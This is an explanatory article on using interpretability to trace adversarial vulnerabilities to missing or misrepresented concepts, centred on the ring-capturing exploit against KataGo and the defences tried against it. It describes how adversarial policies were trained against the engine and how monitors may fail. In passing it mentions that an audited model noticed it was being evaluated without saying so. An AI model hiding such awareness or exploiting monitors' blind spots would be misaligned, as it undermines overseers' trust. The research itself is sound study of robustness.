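# Tracing adversarial vulnerabilities to concepts a network fails to represent

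## What it means for a network to lack a concept, and how one can tell

An adversarial attack on a neural network is an input designed to make the network fail. Some attacks stop working after a small repair, but others keep returning in slightly different forms, which suggests that the network lacks a concept it needs or has learned a wrong version of it. Interpretability research, the study of what a network computes between input and output, offers tools that might find the faulty concept.

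KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, is a well-known case. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that an adversary can lead it to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. A beginner would save the group by counting its liberties, the empty points beside it that the opponent must fill before capturing. KataGo may lack the concept of a liberty, or it may have a version that fails on rings. Knowing which is true might help its developers predict which repairs will last.

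A concept, such as liberties, is a property of the input that matters for the task. For a language model, a concept might be who wrote a text.

### Reading a concept from activations

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights fixed in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, written h. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but if the network encodes a concept, some pattern in them carries the information. That pattern is the concept's representation.

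The usual way to look for one is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read the concept from the activations while they leave the network itself alone. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, b is a constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. Suppose a layer has only three activations, the concept is "this group has at most two liberties", and training on labelled positions gives w = (1.5, 0.5, −1.0) and b = −1.0. In position A the activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), so w·h = 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. Adding b gives 1.0, and p is 0.73. In position B the activations are (0.4, 1.0, 0.9), so w·h = 0.2. Adding b gives −0.8, and p is 0.31. The probe therefore classifies the group in A as having at most two liberties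 and the group in B as having more. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of activations.

### Absent, misrepresented and unused concepts

To diagnose a family of exploits is to claim that they work because a stated concept is absent, misrepresented or unused.

A concept is absent from a network if the network does not encode it in any form that anyone has found. Because this claim rests on a search, it requires that several kinds of probe fail to find the concept at every layer. It also requires evidence that the probes could have found it. The same probes should detect a comparable concept in this network, or this concept in a network that handles it well.

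A misrepresented concept is harder to spot because the network encodes it by a rule that agrees with the true one on ordinary inputs but departs from it on others. Large Go groups usually have many liberties, so a network that judged a group's safety by its size would be right in nearly every normal game but badly wrong about a large group whose liberties had run out. Evidence for this diagnosis has to show that the two rules agree on ordinary inputs, that the network's encoding has a systematic error on the exploit, and that its behaviour follows that error.

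A concept is unused if a probe can read it from the activations but it does not govern the network's behaviour when it should. To establish this, one must show that the probe succeeds on the inputs where the network fails, and also that changing the encoded value does not change the behaviour.

These failures need different repairs. A network that lacks the concept needs training, or a new design, that creates it. A network that has learned a wrong rule needs examples on which that rule and the right one give different answers, and a few more ordinary games will not supply them. If the network encodes the concept but doesn't use it, it may need only a stronger link between the concept and its behavior.

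### What a probe cannot settle

A network may represent a concept even when a linear probe fails to detect it, because the concept may be in another layer or encoded nonlinearly. For example, two activations might each be +1 or −1, with the concept present only when they are equal. To detect the concept, a linear probe would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which together imply b > 0. To reject the unequal cases, it would need w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which imply b < 0. No linear probe can meet all four conditions, even though the two activations fully determine whether the concept is present.

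A probe with its own hidden layer can solve this example. But given enough training data and the raw board, a powerful probe could learn to count liberties by itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the Go network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can get those labels right only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

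The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was barely more accurate but could memorise far more. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, 31.4 against 26.0.

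*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, points out that low selectivity does not show that a concept is missing. Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads concepts by prompting the language model, and the method scored 74.48% on random tags. By the usual rule, that score made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot already carry the information in a random labelling.

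A control is most informative when it targets the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. To control for this, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes still beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

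Even a selective probe may fail on unfamiliar inputs, and exploits are designed to be unfamiliar. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe for harmful requests on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, that scored 99.6% on data like its training set but 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests. Such a drop could mean that the network misrepresents the concept, or only that the probe learned surface patterns such as typical wording. A second probe, trained on data that includes exploits, can help distinguish the two. If it succeeds on exploits that were not in its training data, the activations do carry the true value.

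*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes questions about a model's structure from questions about its decisions, and probes address the former. A successful probe shows that a concept is available at a given layer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the concept, because activations carry a lot of information that later layers ignore.

### Changing one thing at a time

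Minimal pairs narrow the gap. These are two inputs that differ only in the concept under study: two Go positions, say, that match except that one leaves the ring a liberty fewer. If the network's move does not change when it should, the experimenter has isolated the failure without opening the network. The activations can add to this. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state the common assumption that a layer's activations are roughly a sum of directions, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

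h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

If two inputs differ by an amount k in concept j and hardly at all in other concepts, the difference between their activations is about k·v_j, where v_j is the direction for concept j. Such pairs are hard to build, however. In Go, for example, moving one stone also changes territory, threats and the best move elsewhere on the board.

A stronger test is to intervene, changing the activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes too. In the worked example, adding 0.514 times w to the activations of position B gives about (1.17, 1.26, 0.39). The probe's output rises from 0.31 to 0.73, the same as for position A. The experimenter then lets the remaining layers run. If KataGo now defends the group, the direction matters to its play. If its play doesn't change, the network may not use the concept, or it may use another copy that the probe missed. The experimenter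 also needs to compare the result with a change of equal size in a random direction, because any large enough change can disturb a network.

Probes, pairs and interventions all start from a concept that someone has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody had listed. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each unit will match one concept. The method suits networks that store more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. If no unit matches a concept, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks it, because the autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly.

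By late 2026, two leading laboratories had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks' mechanisms fully and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's text may catch less. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

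Some newer tools turn activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the auditors checked their findings by other means. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens, a linear map at each layer that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. These tools are better at finding concepts a model represents but does not use than concepts it lacks, because a concept's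 omission from a description is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Explanations that need no missing concept

Much of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from image classifiers, where changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these attacks to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the right answer well but are brittle and mean nothing to a person. One of the paper's experiments is hard to explain otherwise. The researchers altered pictures imperceptibly until a classifier gave a different answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and then labelled each picture with that answer. A new network trained on these pictures, which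 look mislabelled to any person, classified ordinary pictures correctly.

If an attack works by exploiting fragile patterns in the training data, it contains real evidence for the wrong answer. A new network should then be able to learn something useful from attacks alone, and removing those patterns from the training data should give some protection. Neither result is expected if the network lacks a concept. If KataGo loses rings of stones because it miscounts their liberties, a new network trained to copy its moves in those positions would learn only to lose rings too.

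Researchers disagree about how much of adversarial vulnerability fragile features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that truly useful features should also support good general-purpose representations, and concludes that fragile features do not meet this standard. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

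Superposition suggests a different mechanism. When a layer holds more concepts than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Reading off concept j then gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over every other concept i.

Interference is the total amount that other concepts add to a target concept's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active, but an attacker can slightly raise many concepts at once. If a hundred concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attack raises each by 0.05, the reading moves by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

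*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of very small networks more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed that increasing superposition made such networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training, which means training on examples of attacks, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and had to infer the amount of superposition from how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations. In the network's last stage, strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder units as clean images did.

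Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between directions. The attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical). When a network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks on one network also worked on a second 98% of the time when concepts were arranged the same way in both, and 5% of the time when they were arranged differently. In larger image classifiers, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects well when ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when the classes had ten dimensions (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

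Interference therefore predicts that one can compute an attack from the network's geometry in advance, that the attack will activate many unrelated concepts, and that a wider layer will weaken it. A missing concept instead implies that the failing inputs share a property one can describe in terms of the task, and that a wider layer will not help if training never rewards learning the concept. A misrepresented concept is harder to distinguish from interference, because both give a reading that is right on ordinary inputs and wrong under attack. One has to tell them apart by their errors. A wrong rule about liberties should produce errors that follow some feature of the position, such as the length of the ring, whereas interference should produce errors that follow the pattern of overlaps.

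Researchers now disagree about whether large networks rely on superposition at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic examples, including his own. In his retrained version of an early image model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron signals in one 32-billion-parameter language model have one main function. If he is right, interference is a less general explanation of adversarial vulnerability, and sparse autoencoders are much less needed. The overlaps between classes that Stevinson and colleagues measured would still stand, because they read them directly from the weights.

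Neither account applies neatly to Go, because an attacker can only place whole stones and can't make very small changes to the board. But a strange sequence of legal moves might still activate concepts in combinations that never occur in ordinary games, so having discrete inputs does not rule out interference.

### Three tests of a diagnosis

Almost any failure can be attributed to some missing concept after the fact, so a diagnosis should have to predict something its author did not already know.

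One test of a claim that a network lacks a concept is whether it predicts new inputs on which the network fails. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas worked out what individual neurons in an image classifier respond to, then used these explanations to choose image fragments that changed the classifier's answer as expected when pasted into a picture by hand. Some of these pictures also fooled three other networks trained on the same data. A more demanding test also includes inputs that resemble the exploit but don't depend on the missing concept, which the network should therefore handle correctly.

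Intervening on the concept should also change the failure. If the network misrepresents the concept, writing the correct value into the activations should prevent the failure on exploit inputs, and writing the wrong value into an ordinary position should cause the same mistake. If the concept is absent, there is nothing to overwrite, so the experimenter has to supply it through further training or as an extra input, then test whether the exploit still works. This is weaker evidence, since further training also changes much else in the network.

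The third test is whether the diagnosis predicts which defences will survive an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against a defence already in place. If a network lacks a concept, training it on recorded attacks may teach it only what those attacks looked like, and an attacker who varies their appearance should succeed again. A defence that gives the network the concept should also stop the variations. KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the ring attack still beat the retrained network. A missing concept would explain this, but so would too little training, so the result is stronger evidence for a missing concept if researchers use the diagnosis to predict beforehand which variation will succeed.

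## The cyclic-group exploit in KataGo and what its activations show

### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group along those lines are its liberties, and each counts once even if it touches several of the group's stones. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

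An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group and can play only one stone at a time. A group is dead if it can no longer escape capture, even while its stones are still on the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

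Most large groups in Go have branches that come to an end. Occasionally, a group connects back to itself in a loop, usually around enemy stones. Go researchers call this a cyclic group, and this section calls it a ring. The rules treat rings like any other group, and people count their liberties the same way.

### Policy, value and search

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning.

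The engine combines them in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. From a position x, it steps to the move c with the highest

V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V̄(c) is the average value output over the positions examined so far after move c, and π(c) is the policy's probability for c. S is the number of positions examined at and below a given point in the tree, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search mirrors this rule. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and runs the network on it. The number of positions it examines before a move is called its visits, and the engine usually plays the move that received the most. In training, the policy output learns to match the search's choices, and the value output learns to predict the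 winner.

A wrong judgement about one group therefore affects the search twice, through the policy and through the value output. In a made-up example, α is 1 and S(x) is 101, so the square root is 10. An ordinary move with an average value of 0.90, a policy probability of 0.60 and 59 visits scores 0.90 + 0.60 × 10/60 = 1.00. A move that would save an endangered ring has no visits yet. If the network rates the ring as safe, the move looks pointless, and its policy probability might be 0.005. With the same value of 0.90, it scores 0.90 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.95, so the search keeps examining the ordinary move. The value output also rates the positions after the ordinary move as good. The search corrects the error only if it follows some line of play as far as the capture, where the loss is visible on the board.

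### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against fixed versions of KataGo, the victim. The adversary was a much smaller network of the same type, with 6 blocks of layers, while the victim had 40. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run the victim's network on any position but could not see the weights. When its search reached the victim's turn, it drew a move from the victim's policy output instead of its own. Because a random network loses every game to a strong one, training began against an early, weak KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, the researchers switched to stronger versions, and finally to the strongest one with up to 131,072 search visits.

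This method first produced an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that exploit with a hard-coded rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which learned to capture rings. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The ring-capturing adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, though KataGo is stronger than any human player at about 128 visits. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 games with ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

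In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary played White and made poor moves from the start. By move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 White began a small group in one corner area that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring, and from move 74 White slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only a move or so before the capture.

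The adversary is a weak player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. KataGo beats professionals, yet it loses to an adversary that nearly any amateur can beat, so the adversary's success must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

Other Go engines share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman engines. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and could adapt better to different opponents. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot,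 and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when each engine used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against more engines, including FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. The final version of the adversary, trained against deeper search, set traps that took longer to close, with an average of 8.4 moves between the decisive mistake and the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version. In five positions from games this adversary won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo did not find a correct move even with a billion. This is what one would expect if the network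 misjudges the ring and search corrects the error only when it reaches the capture.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so the numbers a layer computes at one point of the board depend on the previous layer's numbers at that point and the points immediately around it. Information about one end of a large group therefore has to travel to the other end a step at a time, over dozens of layers. KataGo also has some layers that summarise the whole board, but these summaries do not give the liberties of one group.

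Under that limit, an easy way to count liberties is to pass running totals along the group. At each stone, the network takes the total arriving from the east, adds the liberties beside that stone and passes the sum west. Other channels do the same in the other directions. In a branching group, every total starts at the tip of a branch, so each liberty goes into the sum once. A ring has no tip, so a total can travel around it and include the same liberties again.

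A constructed example, far simpler than anything in KataGo, shows the difference. Eight stones, numbered 1 to 8, form a straight chain with three liberties: one beside stone 2, one beside stone 5 and one beside stone 8. At each step, every stone passes each neighbour the number of its own liberties plus the total it received from the opposite side one step earlier. A stone's count is its own liberties plus the totals arriving from both sides. Stone 5 has one liberty and receives one from each side, so its count reaches 3. Further steps don't change this count, because nothing arrives from beyond the ends of the chain. Joining stone 8 to stone 1 turns the chain into a ring with the same three liberties.

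| Steps | Count at stone 5 in the chain | Count at stone 5 in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 | 13 |

After eight steps, each total has gone all the way around the ring. Stone 5 then receives all three liberties from each side and adds its own, for a total of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and every further lap adds 6. Stopping after four steps would give the right answer for the ring, but stone 1 in the chain needs seven steps to receive the liberty beside stone 8, and by then the ring's count is too high. To count both correctly, the network would have to record where each liberty came from or which stones a total had already passed, which would take more of its capacity.

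Wu does not expect trouble with rings as small as this one, because they are very common and a few layers can take in the whole shape. On a real board, eight stones in a ring enclose a single point. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The simple method is then right more than 99.9% of the time, and self-play offers little reward for learning a better one. The adversary's record fits this explanation, since it built rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

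Network researchers have long known about the same kind of fault. In message passing, a standard technique, each node of a network repeatedly sends information to its neighbours. Short loops in the network make the results inaccurate and sometimes useless. *Message passing on networks with loops* (Cantwell and Newman, 2019) describes this problem and gives a corrected version that works on any network, so a method that passes information locally can avoid the error.

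If Wu is right, liberties are a misrepresented concept in KataGo: its count is correct for branching groups and too high for large rings.

### What edited positions can and cannot show

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he cut the ring but kept other tactically important features, including the encirclement of the group inside, the misjudgement disappeared across many positions. Whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the group inside made no consistent difference. He also manually tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions, and all three badly misjudged rings. This suggests that the adversary's win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were low more because it was trained against KataGo than because those engines judge rings better.

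Wu was over 70% confident in the broad claim that local convolutions and a shortage of examples are the main reason for the failure, but he allowed that the details of the counting might be wrong.

Others in the discussion had doubts, including the writer who opened it, who thought liberty counting could not be the whole story because KataGo solves simpler problems involving groups with interior liberties. Wu answered that this supports his explanation, because the network copes with interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. His reply addresses the objection about interior liberties but does not establish the mechanism. The edits show that closing the ring causes the error, but not that the network is counting liberties more than once.

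Another commenter suggested that a convolutional network might be unable to detect a large circle, because the area each point can draw on grows too slowly from layer to layer. The ring would then be an absent concept. The edited positions count against this. Cutting the ring changed the evaluation, so something in the network depends on whether the ring is closed.

A member of Wang's team asked whether the fault might lie in self-play instead of convolution. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, in which any point can draw directly on any other, would do better. Tseng and colleagues later trained one for *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, and it also lost to a cyclic attack, so the weakness does not require convolution. The result is still consistent with the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples, because the transformer also learned from self-play.

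The adversary's training history suggests that rings are part of a larger problem. After about 220 million training steps, it was already beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. Many loose stones in atari surrounded these groups. KataGo with 4,096 visits almost never lost to this version of the adversary. So the network without search misjudges several kinds of large group, and rings may stand out because the error lasts enough moves to defeat search as well.

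### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. Each layer of the KataGo version they attacked has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every point on the board. They ran the network without search and compared its activations on pairs of nearly identical positions. In each of three pairs, one position contained a complete ring and the other a broken or unfinished one:

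- A simple position that the researchers built by hand, in which changing the colours of the marked stones breaks the ring. The ring is dead.
- A position from a game that one of them played against KataGo, in which changing the colour of one stone breaks it. This ring is dead too.
- A position based on one of the adversary's games, in which moving one stone by one point leaves the ring unfinished. Here the ring is alive and KataGo is winning.

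A fourth pair of positions served as a control. It came from the same game as the living ring, but the ring was already broken in both, and moving a stone did not affect it.

These are unusually good minimal pairs. In the three ring pairs, the change did not affect any group's liberty count, whether any group was alive or dead, or the best next moves, and it altered the score by at most one point. Yet for the two dead rings, many versions of KataGo evaluated the paired positions very differently, whereas a network that judged liberties correctly would have treated them alike.

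The researchers then compared nine successive versions of the network on the dead-ring position from the human game: the version they had attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones. Only the last two had trained on the ring positions the developer added. Comparing several versions helps separate the effect of that training from the changes that any further training causes.

For each layer, the researchers took the largest difference between a version's activations and those of the version they had attacked, and divided it by the largest activation in that layer. The versions differed little up to about layer 11. After that the newest one gradually diverged, more clearly from about layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. When the researchers first averaged the activations within each channel, both versions trained on rings separated from the rest after layer 21, while the others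 stayed close together. This suggests that the new training left the early layers mostly unchanged, and that the misjudgement arises later in the network.

Plots of individual channels showed two or three in layer 26 that differed across the whole board between the attacked version and the newest one. The difference was clearest in two channels that the researchers labelled M4 and K15. These two also stood out when the researchers compared a ring with its broken counterpart within the attacked version, both in the hand-built position and in the one from the human game. They stood out more faintly with the living ring and showed nothing unusual in the control pair. Training on rings changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

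### What the channels might carry

The agreement between these comparisons is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers picked two channels by eye from more than 10,000, which would be weak evidence if they had used only one pair of positions. But the same two channels stood out in three pairs and in the comparison between versions, and they were quiet in the control.

What the two channels encode is less clear. They change over the whole board, including places far from the ring, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. Both facts would make sense if the channels carried something global, such as an estimate of who is winning. Breaking a dead ring changes that estimate a lot, so any channel that depends on it would change too. The control does not exclude this, because it changes neither the ring nor the state of the game. A better control would be a pair of positions without rings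 whose evaluations differ just as much.

The living ring offers a partial check. KataGo correctly evaluates this group as safe, so closing the ring should have less effect on its estimate of who is winning, and the channels do respond more weakly. But they still respond, which might mean they encode some measure of how safe the group is. Measuring the change in the value output for this pair would help decide between the two readings. Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root of the problem, only where its effects are strongest.

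The study also included no intervention, such as copying the channels' values from a broken ring into a complete one to see whether KataGo then defended the group. Its result is therefore a correlation across a few positions, which is a good lead for further research.

### Absent or misrepresented

Even so, the study shows that the network responds to whether the ring is closed. A difference of one stone changes both the activations and the evaluation when it should not. It is therefore more likely that the network misrepresents a concept, such as the liberties or safety of a group, to which the ring adds a false contribution.

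In the introduction to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues instead write that Go agents "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. They infer this from the retrained engines' continued losses and did not look for the feature in the activations. Losses alone are equally consistent with a concept that is absent, misrepresented or unused. The researchers also suggest that self-play teaches a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings, which describes a misrepresented concept.

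The two descriptions may also be about different concepts. In the counting example, the ring changes the total although nothing in the calculation marks the group as a ring. A network that worked this way would misrepresent liberties and might also not represent rings as such. Probes trained to distinguish rings from branching groups could help settle this. If they succeeded only by detecting an inflated liberty count, both claims would be partly right.

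### A count that nobody has measured

The central part of Wu's hypothesis, the repeated counting, remains untested. Neither Wu nor Wang's team measured a liberty count inside KataGo, so there is no direct evidence that the network represents a ring as having too many liberties.

In the constructed example, each stone in a ring of n stones with L liberties reaches a count of roughly 2Lt/n after t steps, plus its own liberties. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the overcount will grow from layer to layer, rise with the number of liberties and shrink as the ring gets longer. An experimenter could train a probe to read liberty counts from branching groups and then apply it to rings of different lengths. If the probe's readings followed this pattern, the next step would be to write the true count into the activations and see whether KataGo saves the ring. A network that relied on a vaguer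 rule, such as treating any large enclosing group as safe, should show a different pattern of errors.

However, Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo's input already marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties. For a ring with three liberties, as in the example, the input would include the correct count. Any false count must therefore involve groups with more than three liberties, override the input, or be a count of something other than liberties.

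Wu favours looking for a looser quantity than literal liberties. Commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero that names the ring attack as an open question for interpretability, he argued that a strong network probably tracks the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Capturing a group with two liberties can take three moves if the opponent must first make a preparatory connection. The number can also differ from one fight to another on the same board, so a probe would have no single correct value to learn. He added that Leela Zero sometimes fails to register that a large group is in atari, and took this as a sign that networks learn many rules of thumb rather than a general method.

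He recommended studying eyes, because his tests suggested that networks misjudge them on rings in the same way. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, and more eyes make no difference. If information about part of an eye travelled around the ring and was counted as a second eye, the network should rate the group as completely safe. Overcounting liberties has less predictable effects, since a group with many liberties but no eyes can still die. Studying eyes would also avoid the difficulty with KataGo's liberty inputs.

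No one appears to have published either experiment. Haoxing Du, who studied Leela Zero's policy network, said in the LessWrong discussion that one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting and had made little progress. She still thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably achievable.

Later work on KataGo has mostly examined its outputs. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) removes stones and records how the value output changes, to calculate how much each combination of stones contributes. Most of the combinations it found involve many stones. A ring should make a contribution that depends on every link being in place, so the method could help measure how much closing a ring adds to KataGo's confidence. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds moves to a position and measures how KataGo's forecast of who will own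 each point changes. That could show how far across the board KataGo's error about safety extends, though neither method would reveal what the network had counted to make that error.

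## Three defences against the cyclic exploit as tests of the diagnosis

Attempts to repair KataGo are an indirect test of David Wu's explanation that it misjudges large rings because it has seen too few examples and because it uses convolution. If the shortage of examples is the cause, training KataGo on rings should fix the problem, and if convolution is the cause, a network without convolution should not have the problem.

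Tseng and colleagues tested both remedies in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, along with a version of the first in which an adversary keeps supplying new examples. They judged each defence by training a new adversary against the defended network, usually starting from an existing one. These new adversaries had the same access to the network as the original adversary.

### Adding rings to self-play

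In December 2022, KataGo's developers learned of the exploit and began to include rings in its main training run. They started 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides to the end and learned from the result as usual. When online players found other rings that confused the program, the developers added those too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

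The early results supported Wu. After two months, the network's evaluations and preferred moves had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. Wu inferred that rings had previously been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent, because such a small addition would not otherwise have made such a difference. He also noticed that the network learned some kinds of ring more slowly than others.

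The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% against the undefended network to 0% against the retrained one, but recovered with further training. The adversary then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on rings for five months. Tseng and colleagues trained it further against newer versions, ending with the December 2023 network. It won 65% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, though they estimate that the network is superhuman at 64. The adversary made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and they suspect that the training on rings had removed other ways to win.

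In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But another adversary, trained against the May 2024 network, built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It started from the May 2023 adversary and needed only the equivalent of 293 more days of training on one V100 GPU. Including the training it inherited, it used about 9% as much computation as the network it beat.

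The larger ring also worked against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. KataGo was therefore probably vulnerable to larger rings all along, and learning to handle the December adversary's rings did not remove the weakness. If KataGo had learned a general way to count a ring's liberties, it should have handled both.

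This result counts against the simplest version of the scarcity explanation, in which a modest supply of rings is enough. Scarcity could still be the explanation, because a few tenths of a percent may be too few, or the positions may be too alike.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence supplied far more examples and kept changing them. Tseng and colleagues started with the original adversary and the KataGo network of June 2022, which had never trained on added rings. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the network on games against the latest adversary (18%) and against itself (the rest). They then trained the adversary against the improved network.

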